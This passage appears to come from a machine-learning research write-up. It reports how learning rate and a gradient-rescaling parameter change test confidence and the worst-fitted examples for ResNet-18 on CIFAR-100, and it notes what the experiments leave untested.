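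Changing the learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.0003 had almost no effect when runs were compared at equal training loss. This need not contradict the results of Barsbey and colleagues. If all the steps are small enough for training to follow nearly the same path, the learning rate only changes how fast training moves along it. The highest rate here was far below 0.1, the rate at which the ResNet18 neurons lost their reliance on colour.

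Zhang and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with p between −0.4 and 0.3, a range that includes momentum but not Adam. At a learning rate of 0.01, the final results at three values of p were as follows.

| Measurement | p = −0.4 | p = 0 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 77.6% | 78.7% | 77.1% |
| Median test loss | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.003 |
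| Test loss exceeded by 5% of examples | 4.2 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Share of test examples with loss above 5 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 8.5% |

A larger p made the network more confident on most test examples but more badly wrong on a minority. It also changed which training examples the network fitted worst. The 10% of training examples with the highest loss at p = −0.4 and the 10% with the highest loss at p = 0.3 had an overlap of only 0.125 (intersection divided by union). Some of the change may come from how far each network had trained, since the mean training loss fell from 0.092 at p = −0.4 to 0.0007 at p = 0.3. Without repeated runs at the same p, it is also hard to tell how much of the low overlap is ordinary variation between runs.

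The measurements support the prediction that rescaling gradients changes which features and examples training favours. Zhang and colleagues recorded gradients by parameter type and losses by example, but not the directions of individual neurons, so their results do not test early alignment, the dependence on log(1/scale) or the order in which neurons grow. Testing those predictions would require varying the initial scale and tracking the neurons from the first step, as Min and colleagues did for a two-layer network trained on two digits.
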